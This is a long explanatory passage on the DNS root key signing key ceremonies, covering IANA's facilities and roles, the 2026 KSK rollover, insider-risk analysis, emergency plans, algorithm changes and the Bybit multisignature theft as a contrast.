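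The HSM also does not limit how long a signature is valid. IANA's policy sets a maximum of 21 days, but the dates are part of the data that the HSM signs. If the program requested a signature valid for ten years, resolvers would accept it. Anyone who left the room with such a signature on a false key set could use it until resolvers stopped trusting the KSK.

Some HSMs can run their owner's code inside the protected casing. If an operator moved the checks on dates, format and the link to the previous request into such a device, a tampered computer could no longer bypass them. But the HSM still could not check whether Verisign had meant to send those keys or an intruder there had generated them, so people have to establish that before they let the device sign.

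## The DNS root key ceremony

At a DNS root key ceremony, IANA staff and outside volunteers bring out an HSM, confirm that the signing request came from Verisign, and use the KSK to sign it. Anyone can watch the ceremony online.

### Two facilities and their staff

The operator alternates between its two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At each site, three layers of access control separate the ceremony room from the street. Inside that room, a cage called the safe room contains two safes. The equipment safe holds the HSMs and the encrypted backups. The credentials safe holds seven deposit boxes, one for each of the site's Crypto Officers.

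IANA's procedure divides the work among these roles:

| Role | Filled by | What they control or do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Staff | Runs the session; holds the guard key, which fits every deposit box but opens none by itself |
| Internal witness | Staff | Attests that the session followed the procedure; accompanies the administrator into the safe room |
| Safe controller 1 | Staff | Knows the combination of the equipment safe |
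| Safe controller 2 | Staff | Knows the combination of the credentials safe |
| System administrator | Staff | Fixes technical faults; holds the codes for programming the door and alarm systems |
| External witness | Outsiders, including auditors | Observes |
| Crypto Officer | Outside volunteers | Holds the second key to one deposit box |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | Outside volunteers | Keeps one share of the wrapping key somewhere else |

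A signing session needs at least nine people: a ceremony administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, a system administrator and three Crypto Officers. Staff may enter the ceremony room and the safe room only in authorized pairs, and nobody may stay in either room alone. No safe controller may know the combinations of both safes or work at both sites. ICANN's practice statement also bars anyone who helps control the KSK from helping to control Verisign's ZSK, so one person cannot take part in both the request and the signature.

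The Crypto Officers cannot open any door in the building. Staff escort them throughout, and they need to bring only a small metal key.

### The story of the seven keys

According to a popular story, seven people hold the keys to the internet. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026), a report on the October rollover for the news site The Stack, has a subheading about "the secret group that keeps the internet secure". Branscombe wrote on social media of having expected IANA to ask for help dispelling myths about the "seven keys of the Internet".

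The 21 volunteers are 14 Crypto Officers and seven Recovery Key Share Holders, and several have written about the job under their own names. The story's figure of seven probably comes from the seven officers at each site or the seven share holders. None of the volunteers holds any part of the KSK. Each officer has a key to a deposit box, and each share holder has a share of the key that wraps the backups.

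Even someone with the whole KSK could forge DNS answers but not switch off the internet. After attending as one of the seven officers at Culpeper, Kolkman (2017) called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*.

### How volunteers come and go

Volunteers must come from the technical internet community and be independent of the operator and Verisign. ICANN's practice statement classes their roles as trusted roles, which require in-person identification and checks of employment, references, education and, where the law allows, finances. The operator repeats these checks at least every five years. It also draws up the list of officers, so it appoints the outsiders who are supposed to monitor it.

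The practice statement provides for limited terms, but some have been long. In *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, Martinez Cagnazzo (2025) announced the end of fifteen years as a Crypto Officer. Crypto Officers have been replaced more often in recent years. IANA's schedule lists four replacements from 2013 to 2021 and ten from August 2022 to November 2025.

Replacing an officer mainly means changing a lock. The departing officer and the ceremony administrator open the deposit box together, and the new officer checks the contents. Staff then fit a new lock, and the new officer tries both of its keys. The departing officer does not take away any secret, because the credentials stay in the box and everyone knows the PIN. A departing Recovery Key Share Holder passes on a sealed bag in front of an administrator and an internal witness, and this handover can happen anywhere.

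The officers are volunteers, and no contract obliges them to attend. Each site has seven officers and a session needs only three, so it can go ahead if some are absent.

### Ceremony 62

Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced on 31 March 2026 that ceremony 62 would take place in El Segundo on 12 August, with the next day in reserve. IANA has room for only a few observers, but it streams the sessions. Viewers can read the draft script beforehand, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* recommends for that earlier ceremony.

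Participants had lunch at the facility, and the session was due to start at 1 p.m., or 20:00 UTC. IANA's procedure and practice statement set out the sequence:

1. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room and escort the others in as needed. One safe controller opens the credentials safe.
2. Each Crypto Officer opens their own deposit box, together with the administrator, and takes out a sealed bag of credentials.
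3. The other safe controller opens the equipment safe, and staff take the HSM to the ceremony room, where they check the numbers on its bag and casing.
4. Staff check the signing computer's operating system and start it. The computer has no network connection, so the administrator sets its clock by hand.
5. Three officers' credentials activate the HSM.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive or disc, and the participants confirm that it is genuine.
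7. The HSM signs the key sets in the request, and the administrator copies the result to portable media.
8. The participants deactivate the HSM, seal it and the credentials in bags again, and return everything to the safes.

Most of the ceremony is preparation. According to the timestamps in the file names on *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, the HSM's log dates from 21:12 UTC and the first signing run began at 22:01, two hours after the scheduled start. Three more runs began within the next 16 minutes.

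The agenda also included destroying two old HSMs, which IANA had introduced in 2019 and 2022. IANA afterwards published a certificate of their destruction, along with footage from three cameras, the annotated script and the logs from the computer and the HSM.

### Checking the computer and the request

IANA publishes the signing computer's whole operating system, a 614-megabyte file called coen-2.0.1, and its SHA-256 hash. Anyone can download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the one that staff check at the ceremony. If the two hashes match, the disc or drive in the room contains the published system.

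A matching hash does not prove that the published system is free of errors or back doors. ICANN's practice statement requires an outside review of the critical code that the operator writes. Others have also had time to inspect the system, since the same version was new at ceremony 57 in April 2025, according to a Crypto Officer's account from LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. But a computer with rigged firmware could display the correct hash and still run something else, so the operator has to guard the machine as well as the software.

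Verisign's request is a file of nine bundles, one for each ten-day slot in the coming quarter, according to CircleID. Each bundle contains the public keys for that slot and the dates when the signature should start and expire. Before every ceremony, IANA's staff must compute the file's hash and confirm it with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.

The participants check again during the session, in one of two ways. A Verisign representative they know can read out the hash, either in the room or over a speakerphone. Otherwise, they can rely on the signing program's check against the previous request. The *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) allowed only the phone call, and the ceremony could not continue if the hashes differed. The guide also specified reading the hash as a list of words, one for each byte, because listeners can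 follow 32 ordinary words more easily than 64 letters and digits.

Comparing the hashes shows whether someone swapped or altered the request on its way from Verisign, since changing a single key changes the hash. However, if an intruder at Verisign had altered the request before anyone computed its hash, the representative would read out the hash of the altered request, and it would match. The Crypto Officers could not detect this from the hash because it looks to them like a string of random words.

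### Four signing runs

An ordinary ceremony needs one signing run. Ceremony 62 had four because KSK-2024 was due to replace KSK-2017 in the quarter the ceremony covered, and the operator wanted signatures ready in case it had to delay or reverse the switch.

| Start (UTC) | Label of the log | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 22:01 | Forward, phase D to E | Switch to KSK-2024 as planned |
| 22:07 | Back-out, phase E to D | Return to KSK-2017 after the switch |
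| 22:12 | Extend, phase D to D | Postpone the switch and keep signing with KSK-2017 |
| 22:17 | Back-out, phase C to C | Apparently, withdraw KSK-2024 from the root altogether |

The phase letters follow ICANN's *2017 KSK Rollover Operational Implementation Plan* (2016), written for the previous key replacement. In phase C, only the old key appears in the root. In phase D, the new key appears beside it so that resolvers can begin to trust it, but the old key still signs. In phase E, the new key takes over signing. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) explains that each phase begins with a calendar quarter but can last for several. An extension can be routine. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, the page for the April session, also lists a run labelled "Extend Phase D to D", because KSK-2024 was to remain published without signing for one more quarter.

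In the forward run, KSK-2017 signed the key set for the first slot, 1 to 10 October, and KSK-2024 signed those for the other eight slots, so the changeover fell on 11 October.

If each run covered all nine slots, the session produced 36 signed key sets, but Verisign needed only nine because it selects one set to publish in each slot. The Crypto Officers thus helped to authorize four possible courses in August, and the choice between them came later and did not require another meeting. This helps in an emergency, when gathering three officers could take days and resolvers might already be failing. It also means that the officers' presence cannot count as approval of the course that ICANN and Verisign eventually take.

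ICANN's 2016 plan describes backing out of a key rollover as "a significant step" and includes no contingency for what happens afterward. Backing out is possible only until the operator revokes KSK-2017, which JPRS says will happen on 11 January 2027.

### Limits on each signature

IANA's policy allows the KSK to sign only the root's key set, limits each signature's validity to 21 days, and forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days in the future.

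A new slot begins every ten days, so each 21-day signature overlaps the next by about 11 days, and the old set still works if Verisign publishes a new one late. The overlap does not help if the operator misses a whole quarter's ceremony, so the procedure requires each ceremony to be held at least 33 days before the quarter it covers.

In ceremony 62, the last slot began on 20 December. A 21-day signature for it expires on 10 January, 151 days after the ceremony. The year before, IANA held the corresponding ceremony on 16 July, which made the interval 178 days, two days short of the 180-day limit. The limit therefore normally prevents the operator from signing two full quarters at once. The policy makes an exception for disasters, as in 2020, if the executives of both operators approve. The KSK operator must then keep the extra signatures locked away until they come within the limit.

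Short signature lifetimes are most useful if someone steals a ZSK. To fool a resolver, the thief also needs a key set that contains the stolen ZSK and carries a valid KSK signature. Any published set containing that ZSK works until its signature expires. Once Verisign has replaced the ZSK, the thief can keep using the last such set for at most three weeks. If the thief also had the signatures for later slots, the attack could continue until the end of the quarter or slightly beyond. ICANN's practice statement therefore classifies signatures on future key sets as confidential, which is unusual in such a public process.

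The signing program has to apply these limits. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) lists a signing-policy configuration as one component of the program, along with those that read requests and produce signatures. Anyone reviewing the system for a ceremony should therefore check this configuration as closely as the code.

### What the Crypto Officers can prevent

A normal session requires at least three of a site's seven Crypto Officers, so if five stayed away, staff would have no authorized way to hold one there. But the officers' credentials always stay in deposit boxes in the building, and the operator has a procedure for opening a box without its owner's key. Staff force the box open, check the contents and replace the lock.

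IANA's 2022 procedure requires one Crypto Officer for this, along with an administrator, an internal witness and the controller of the credentials safe. In Schlyter and colleagues' guide, the officer who attended was the new one taking over the box. ICANN's later practice statement requires three officers to be present whenever anyone opens a box. Neither rule would physically prevent dishonest staff from drilling a box open.

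Four conspirators could activate an HSM: an administrator, an internal witness and one controller for each safe. They could enter the safe room, open both safes, force open three deposit boxes and use the credentials inside with the officers' common PIN. This would meet the HSM's threshold of three valid credentials.

This changes the estimate in ICANN's practice statement. The earlier result of about one in three million was for a corrupt group that includes three Crypto Officers. If the staff don't need the officers, the chance on the same assumptions is 0.0975⁴, or about one in 11,000.

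The officers therefore mainly make misuse hard to hide. If conspirators replaced a broken lock, an officer would find at the next visit that their key did not fit the new one. If they put the credentials in a new bag, the officer would see that its number differed from the one on record.

That visit may be a long way off, because the two sites alternate, which puts sessions at each about six months apart, and not every officer attends. The officer who wrote for LACNIC names only four officers at ceremony 57. Conspirators could choose the boxes of officers who were unlikely to attend the next session, and might then have a year before anyone tried the locks.

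The operator could make such a conspiracy harder by letting the officers take their credentials home, as the Recovery Key Share Holders do with their shares. Four members of staff would then have to steal three cards from three people, possibly in three countries. But officers would lose or damage cards, and thieves could use any card they found because the PIN is public. The present arrangement protects availability better but requires trusting the building's staff.

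Officers who disagree with a planned signature can still refuse to take part and can explain why in public. The operator could physically override them, but could hardly do so in secret.

### Equipment, records and an audience

The rules of the ceremony depend on equipment to very different degrees.

| Rule | What enforces it | If insiders break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The HSM needs three credentials | The HSM | It stays locked |
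| Staff enter in pairs | The door system | The system denies access, unless someone has reprogrammed it |
| Officers open their own boxes | Two-key locks | The damage is visible |
| Signatures last at most 21 days | The signing program | The HSM signs anyway, and the logs may show it |
| Three officers stay while the HSM is active | The people in the room | The cameras record it |

The HSM's rule is the only safeguard that withstands people who control the building, though one person with enough credentials could satisfy it. For the other safeguards, the operator relies on somebody noticing a breach.

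After each root key ceremony, staff examine the door and equipment logs, check them for tampering and store copies off site. They keep the records on site for at least a year and in an archive for at least ten. An accounting firm audits the operation every year and publishes its findings. ICANN's practice statement requires the firm to be independent of ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor, and bars the firm's staff from any part in controlling the key.

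These records would probably catch one dishonest employee, but they are less reliable against a group that includes a system administrator, who has the codes for the doors and the intrusion alarm. The annual auditors would have to uncover such a group from evidence its members could have altered.

Public broadcasts are harder to manipulate because outsiders can keep their own recordings. A viewer with the script can notice if the administrator skips a step, and can later compare the footage with the published logs. But departures from the script are common. According to the LACNIC account, ceremony 57 was the first without one in the officer's two years. When a card fails or a lock sticks, the ceremony administrator consults an internal witness and decides what to do, and the operator handles the event as an incident. Most exceptions are surely harmless, but viewers who see one at nearly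 every session may stop asking about them.

Publicity makes a scheduled ceremony difficult to corrupt, but it does not protect against an unauthorized extra one, which conspirators could hold in the middle of the night without an audience. They could then use the resulting key set against a few chosen victims without publishing it in the root, where researchers might spot it.

### Certificate authorities and Zcash

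Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of secure websites, also generate their root keys in scripted ceremonies, though the public usually cannot watch. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body, requires the authority to have a qualified auditor witness the session or to record it on video. An auditor must also report on whether the authority followed its script.

A certificate authority mainly has to convince browser makers, who decide which roots their software accepts. If they lose confidence in an authority, they can remove its root in an update, and its customers can buy certificates elsewhere. The DNS has only one root, so resolver operators who lost confidence in IANA would have no competing root to turn to. ICANN therefore has more reason than a certificate authority to let everyone see how it handles the key.

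In 2016, the cryptocurrency Zcash held a ceremony to generate the public parameters needed for its private transactions. The parameters had to be computed from a secret number, and anyone who knew that number could have created counterfeit coins undetected. Six participants therefore generated the parameters together, each contributing a random number and then destroying it.

A simplified version uses the powers of 8 modulo 103 from the earlier examples. The first participant draws 3 and publishes 8³ = 100. The second draws 5 and raises 100 to the fifth power, which gives 66. This is 8¹⁵, so the secret is 15, but neither participant has seen it. With numbers of realistic size, recovering the secret would take both contributions, so it can't be recovered once either participant has destroyed theirs. With six participants, all six would have to cheat to recover the secret, so one honest participant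 is enough to protect it.

The equivalent for a signing root would be a 6-of-6 rule, under which losing a single share makes the key unusable. Zcash could accept such a rule because the secret was meant to be lost, but the KSK is needed for signing every quarter.

The ceremony did not protect Zcash from a mistake in the underlying cryptography. In 2019, Zcash's developers disclosed that the published record of the ceremony contained extra values that an attacker could have used to counterfeit coins, even though the participants had destroyed their secrets. The developers had fixed the flaw in 2018 and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

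## Interrupted ceremonies, lost equipment and key replacement

The DNS root operator had held key ceremonies for almost ten years before it first had to delay one, in February 2020, because a safe in El Segundo would not open. Two months later the volunteers could not travel, and in 2023 the operator learned that the maker of its HSMs was leaving the business.

### A lock that failed

The manufacturer had discontinued the locks on both safes, so staff planned to open each safe and fit a new lock model before ceremony 40. The first replacement went smoothly. On 11 February, the day before the ceremony, the second lock failed and staff could not open the safe. According to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), the fault did not endanger the contents, and the operator could move the session to Culpeper if necessary.

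One of the Crypto Officers describes the repair in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). A certified locksmith drilled through the safe to release the lock, the method the manufacturer prescribes. The job should have taken a few hours but took two days. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* reports that the drilling took 20 hours and that IANA staff guarded the site in shifts. The participants held the ceremony on the evening of Saturday, 15 February, and skipped a few optional steps.

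The 3-of-7 rule made no difference, because a ceremony at that site needs the contents of both safes. The operator had to find three officers who could stay a few extra days. It also had time to spare. Under IANA's current rule, a ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, which would have put the deadline at 28 February.

### Volunteers' keys in staff hands

Ceremony 41 was scheduled for 23 April 2020 in Culpeper, when much of the world was under lockdown. Without new signatures, validation of the root would have failed from July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out four options, which the board approved a week before the ceremony.

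| Option | Who would attend | When to move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least three of Culpeper's officers, as usual | If ICANN lost confidence in the planned date |
| B | Culpeper's three US-based officers | If they could not meet by 8 May |
| C | Staff from the Los Angeles area, in El Segundo | If they could not meet by 19 June |
| D | Nobody; signing stops, and resolver operators have to turn off validation | |

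Option B would have turned the 3-of-7 rule into 3-of-3, so a single illness could have stopped the session. ICANN chose option C.

El Segundo has its own Crypto Officers, who lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*, reports that four of them, one more than the HSM required, mailed their deposit-box keys to four different members of staff. Each officer wrapped the key in opaque material, presumably so that nobody could copy its shape, and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. Under the plan, staff would open the bags only during the ceremony, so the officers could check on the livestream that their keys were in the same condition as before. IANA had also considered drilling the deposit boxes open, but after February's experience it preferred to have the keys mailed.

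Only seven people were in the facility for Root KSK Ceremony 41, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They signed key sets covering nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again in 2020. The logs on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) page show that the three signing runs began within 13 minutes of one another.

By the usual pattern, the last of these signatures would have expired about 354 days after the ceremony, nearly twice the 180-day limit. IANA's policy committee had added an exception for disasters to the policy earlier that month. ICANN gave Verisign the later signatures on the normal schedule, and IANA's cryptographic key manager announced the last handover on 16 November (Pavez 2020). The arrangement provided more time but weakened security somewhat, because Verisign had to generate ZSKs up to a year before they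 went out of use and protect them until then.

Sergey Myasoedov objected to the plan on a mailing list for DNS operators, arguing that the volunteers were the only source of confidence in the process. Davies (2020), the head of IANA, replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that anyone could watch the proceedings and that an outside firm audited them. This answers the worry about the session itself, but viewers could not see what happened to the four keys beforehand, when employees of ICANN and its affiliate held everything needed to use the KSK. Separate recipients and sealed bags made misuse harder, though the volunteers had to trust staff not to pool the keys.

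The plan also set a date for ending this concentration of control, when staff were to return the keys by courier. At Ronin, by contrast, nobody revoked the temporary permission. But returning a metal key is not quite as secure as revoking a permission, because a copy would still open the box until somebody changed the lock.

### A key tied to one maker's hardware

IANA had hoped to replace KSK-2017 in 2021, but the pandemic delayed preparations, and normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. By April 2023, IANA was ready to generate a new key for use from about 2025 to 2029. Two weeks before the ceremony, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) announced that the manufacturer of the Keyper would stop making it and offer no replacement.

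A Keyper can transfer a key in encrypted form to another Keyper, but not to a different vendor's device. This makes theft harder, but it also meant a new KSK would be usable only as long as IANA had working Keypers. IANA generated KSK-2023 anyway, on 27 April, because having no new key would have limited its options further. It also bought spare devices and looked into replacing the batteries in old ones.

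In July, Mitchell (2023) announced in *Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* that IANA would copy KSK-2023 to the second site but not yet add it to the published trust anchors. IANA expected to generate another key on new hardware and kept KSK-2023 in case that took too long. The following February, Mitchell (2024) confirmed that IANA had chosen the Thales Luna HSM. IANA generated KSK-2024 on 26 April 2024, a year after KSK-2023, which it now lists as "Abandoned".

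Abandoning KSK-2023 disrupted no lookups because no resolver relied on it. Resolvers did rely on KSK-2017, and the operator could not move that key to the Luna either. Changing HSM supplier therefore required changing the DNS root's trust anchor, and the operator had to keep signing with Keypers until resolvers around the world trusted the new key.

Verisign had the same supplier and moved the ZSK to Thales HSMs on 1 July 2025. According to its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, Verisign kept the previous quarter's ZSK in the root zone longer than usual so that it could switch back. Resolver operators didn't need to do anything, because the KSK signs each new ZSK. But both root keys again depend on a single manufacturer, so if Thales left the business or shipped a serious flaw, both root key operators would be affected at the same time.

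An operator can reduce its dependence on one HSM maker by requiring a standard export format, but this gives thieves another way to attack. With threshold signatures, the operator could divide the key among devices from several makers and replace them one at a time, but few commercial HSMs can compute the partial signatures.

### Missing recovery shares

The operator also has to plan for losing shares of the wrapping key, which it needs to read the KSK's backups if its HSMs fail. Rebuilding the wrapping key takes five of its seven shares. IANA requires written procedures for the permanent loss of two to four shares and for the loss of more than four. The first range includes losses on both sides of the threshold, because the remaining holders can still rebuild the key after two losses but not after three or four.

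| Shares lost | Shares left | If no HSM still holds the wrapping key | If one HSM still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 or 6 | Five holders can rebuild it | Staff can issue a new set of shares |
| 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | Nobody can read the backups | Staff can issue a new set of shares |
| 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 | Nobody can read the backups | Staff can issue a new set of shares |

The policy gives no reason for drawing the line at four. It would fit a 3-of-7 threshold, under which three remaining shares are enough.

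With three or four shares gone, recovery has to start from an HSM that still holds the wrapping key. Each site has more than one HSM, and the policy provides for restoring both the wrapping key and the KSK from one to another. An HSM can also export the wrapping key as seven new shares, as it did when the operator first set it up. Losing shares doesn't interrupt ordinary signing, which needs only the Crypto Officers and a working HSM. The danger is that the operator doesn't replace the missing shares before losing every HSM, perhaps because devices of the same model share a fault.

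If thieves may have the missing shares, issuing new shares is not enough, because five old shares would still recover the same wrapping key. The operator would have to generate a new wrapping key, re-encrypt the KSK's backups with it and destroy the old backups.

If nobody can recover the KSK, the policy's last resort is to install a wrapping key on new HSMs and generate another KSK.

### Loss and compromise

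IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) separately lists events that leave the operator unable to use the key and those that leave it unable to protect the key. Equipment theft is on both lists because the operator may lose the key and someone else may obtain it.

| | Lost KSK | Compromised KSK |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes | All HSMs fail, or no backup works | Somebody breaks the algorithm |
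| When the operator finds out | At the next ceremony at the latest | Possibly only after an attack |
| Can the old key vouch for a new one? | No | Yes, but a thief can use it too |
| Can the operator revoke the old key? | No | Yes, and it must |

In both cases, the operator aims to publish a new trust anchor within 48 hours. If it can't arrange a ceremony in time, it has to generate an interim key "using the best available means". It must then hold a ceremony within 90 days to generate an official replacement.

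After a loss, resolver operators have to install the new trust anchor by hand or through a software update, and the plan allows them at least 30 days. Verisign is guaranteed to have at least 33 days of signatures left when the loss is discovered. If generating the key takes two days and operators get 30 days, that leaves one day to spare. Ceremonies usually take place early enough to add a few weeks, but IANA would still have to reach people around the world who may not have thought about their resolver's trust anchor in years.

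After a compromise, the operator can still sign, so resolvers could in principle learn the new key automatically. But they must first observe it for 30 days, during which a thief could forge answers. Revoking the stolen key at once would stop the thief, but resolvers that trust no other root key would then be unable to validate signatures. The plan therefore provides for an automatic changeover only "in favorable circumstances". If resolvers already trusted a standby key, the operator could switch to it and revoke the stolen key immediately.

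### From KSK-2017 to KSK-2024

A planned rollover avoids these problems because resolvers have time to learn the new key while the old one still works.

| Date | Step | What changes for resolvers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates KSK-2024 | Nothing |
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 appears in the root, in a key set signed by KSK-2017 | Those that update automatically start a 30-day wait |
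| 10 February 2025 | The wait ends | They trust both keys |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 signs for the first time, and KSK-2017 stops | Those that trust only KSK-2017 can no longer validate the root |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA revokes KSK-2017 | Those that update automatically stop trusting it |
| 22 March 2027 | KSK-2017 leaves the root | Nothing, if they have seen the revocation |

A resolver must wait 30 days before accepting a new key, or as long as the first key set containing that key may be cached, if that is longer. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes the standard's explanation that the resolver must see at least two valid key sets containing the new key before accepting it. An attacker who slipped a false key into one signed set would therefore not immediately gain a lasting trust anchor.

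Some resolver software, such as PowerDNS Recursor, relies on new software versions instead of updating itself this way, as Arends pointed out in a checklist for operators. Unbound, another common resolver, does update itself, and an August 2024 release also included KSK-2024, five months before the key appeared in the root.

KSK-2024 took over at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. ICANN reported four days later that the switch had gone to plan, according to JPRS. Some resolvers could keep using the old key set for up to two days, so failures did not all appear at once. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, reports that Google's public resolver was still returning the set signed by KSK-2017 the morning after the switch.

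Domain Brief found no major outages but some isolated failures. An administrator of Zimbra mail servers wrote that machines running Ubuntu 22.04 or older with DNSSEC validation could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever validation was on. A few forum posts can't show how many systems were affected, especially since most people whose router fails would not suspect the DNS root.

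That uncertainty delayed the first rollover, which ICANN had planned for 11 October 2017. A new feature in resolver software had begun reporting which root keys each resolver trusted. CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) describes how Verisign shared its data with ICANN. About 500 of the roughly 12,000 resolvers in ICANN's survey trusted only the old key. ICANN postponed the change and tried to contact the owners of those resolvers, but about 80 percent had not replied by December, according to Murphy.

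The survey counted resolvers, each of which might serve one household or millions of customers. In August 2018, five of the 22 members of ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee still wanted more research before the key change. The highest forecasts were of two million affected users. ICANN changed the key on 11 October 2018 and found few problems, most of which operators fixed quickly. The delay may have helped, but nobody can say how much, because ICANN never had a reliable count of the people at risk.

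After ICANN revoked KSK-2010 in January 2019, traffic to the root servers surged. Murphy quotes a Verisign engineer's early explanation that the revoked key had triggered unexpected behavior in some resolvers. The same could happen when KSK-2017 is revoked in January 2027. Until then, KSK-2017 remains a valid trust anchor, so a thief who obtained it could still forge answers even though the operator has stopped using it for ordinary signing.

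### Changing the algorithm

KSK-2024 uses RSA, like its predecessors. IANA's policy requires a 2048-bit key, on the reasoning that nobody should be able to derive the private key during its expected five years of use. The next KSK is due to use ECDSA P-256, a signature algorithm based on the discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve. ECDSA is now more common than RSA in signed zones, and its signatures are much smaller.

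ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) responds to 12 public comments and confirms that the plan will go ahead unchanged. The rollover starts in the second quarter of 2027. The root will contain both an RSA and an ECDSA KSK for about two years, and Domain Brief gives 2029 as the year the RSA key goes out of use. ECDSA signatures will appear a quarter before the ECDSA keys. If both appeared together, a resolver might fetch the new keys while its cache still held older records without matching signatures.

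Signing everything twice makes DNS replies larger, and replies above 1,232 bytes may force resolvers to retry over a slower connection. ICANN therefore plans to shrink the RSA ZSK from 2048 to 1536 bits. An RSA signature is as long as its key, so it will shrink from 256 bytes to 192. The added ECDSA signature takes 64 bytes, which brings the total back to 256, plus some overhead for the second signature's record. Verisign estimated that 1 to 5 percent of replies would still exceed 1,232 bytes.

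Several commenters objected that the smaller key lowers the ZSK's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each bit lost halves the work of an attack, so breaking the key would take between 65,000 and four million times less effort. ICANN and its security committee replied that each ZSK is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short for a brute-force attack with current capabilities. The committee also recommended an independent estimate of the cost of such an attack, but ICANN did not include this in its list of next steps.

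Some commenters suggested moving the ZSK to ECDSA first, which would make the smaller RSA key unnecessary. ICANN rejected this because it would break a DNSSEC rule about which algorithms must sign a zone, and some older resolvers might then reject genuine data.

The choice of algorithm became harder to judge in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Two days earlier, the Financial Times had reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings do not break RSA-2048, according to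 bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

If that report is right, the weaknesses do not affect KSK-2024, but they may affect a 1536-bit ZSK. It is unclear from the statement and the report whether they affect ECDSA. ICANN is preparing to move away from the only combination of algorithm and key size that the newspaper's sources have described as unaffected. It should try to find out, confidentially if necessary, whether the weaknesses extend to P-256 before it generates the first ECDSA key in spring 2027.

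Divided custody offers no protection against a broken signing algorithm, because anyone who can compute the private key from the public one needs no cards, shares or accomplices. The emergency plan treats a broken algorithm as a compromise, but a replacement key that used the same algorithm would be just as weak. Signing the root with both RSA and ECDSA would give the operator a second algorithm to fall back on. But resolvers would generally accept a valid signature of either kind until the operator withdrew the broken algorithm, so a forger would only have to break the weaker one.

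Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. The DNS root cannot easily do the same, because even the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, almost twice the maximum size ICANN wants for an entire DNS reply.

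## When authorized signers approve the wrong thing

Thieves who can get authorized signers to approve a false request don't need to break the signing algorithm or steal any shares. A threshold alone does not prevent this, because the signatures are genuine. Two record thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges happened this way. In February 2025, three signers at Bybit unknowingly gave away control of a wallet worth about $1.5 billion. In October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance by sending their own requests to a service that signed payments automatically.

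### Bybit's three signatures

The Bybit wallet was a cold wallet, meant for storing funds away from the internet. It was also a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. Its multisignature scheme required at least three of Bybit's signers to approve each transaction. They reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the wallet's supplier, and approved them on devices that held their private keys.

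Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the theft from the forensic findings and public records:

1. The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to alter the website's code. The site kept working normally except when a Bybit signer was about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet.
2. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer.
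3. When a signer clicked to approve it, the site sent a different transaction to the signing device. Afterwards it put the original details back, so the next signer saw the routine transfer too.
4. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves, which the contract allows anyone to do.
5. The contract checked the signatures, which were genuine, and carried out the instruction. This replaced the wallet's program with one that the attackers controlled.
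6. The attackers emptied the wallet, taking 401,347 ether and other assets.

The transaction the signers approved moved no money. It was a change of control, disguised as a transfer of zero tokens.

Rivas and colleagues had to infer part of what the signers saw. Safe's website presumably displayed the intended transfer, but the signing devices received the real request. If a device could not display the request in readable form, its owner had to sign blind, without being able to check the data independently. A better device would have shown the separate fields, but the crucial instruction would still have been a long string of digits. The clearest warning was a field containing 1 instead of the usual 0, which made the wallet run another contract's code as if it were its own. Even a signer who noticed this might have approved the request, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with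 the same setting in January.

Software could have caught the mismatch more easily than a person. The first signature was for the false transaction, but the site then attached it to the original one, which it did not match. Safe's server apparently accepted it anyway. Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches.

### Three signers and one screen

If three signers each independently miss a false request 10 percent of the time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if all three read the same falsified display showing an ordinary transfer, the chance that they all approve it can approach 100 percent.

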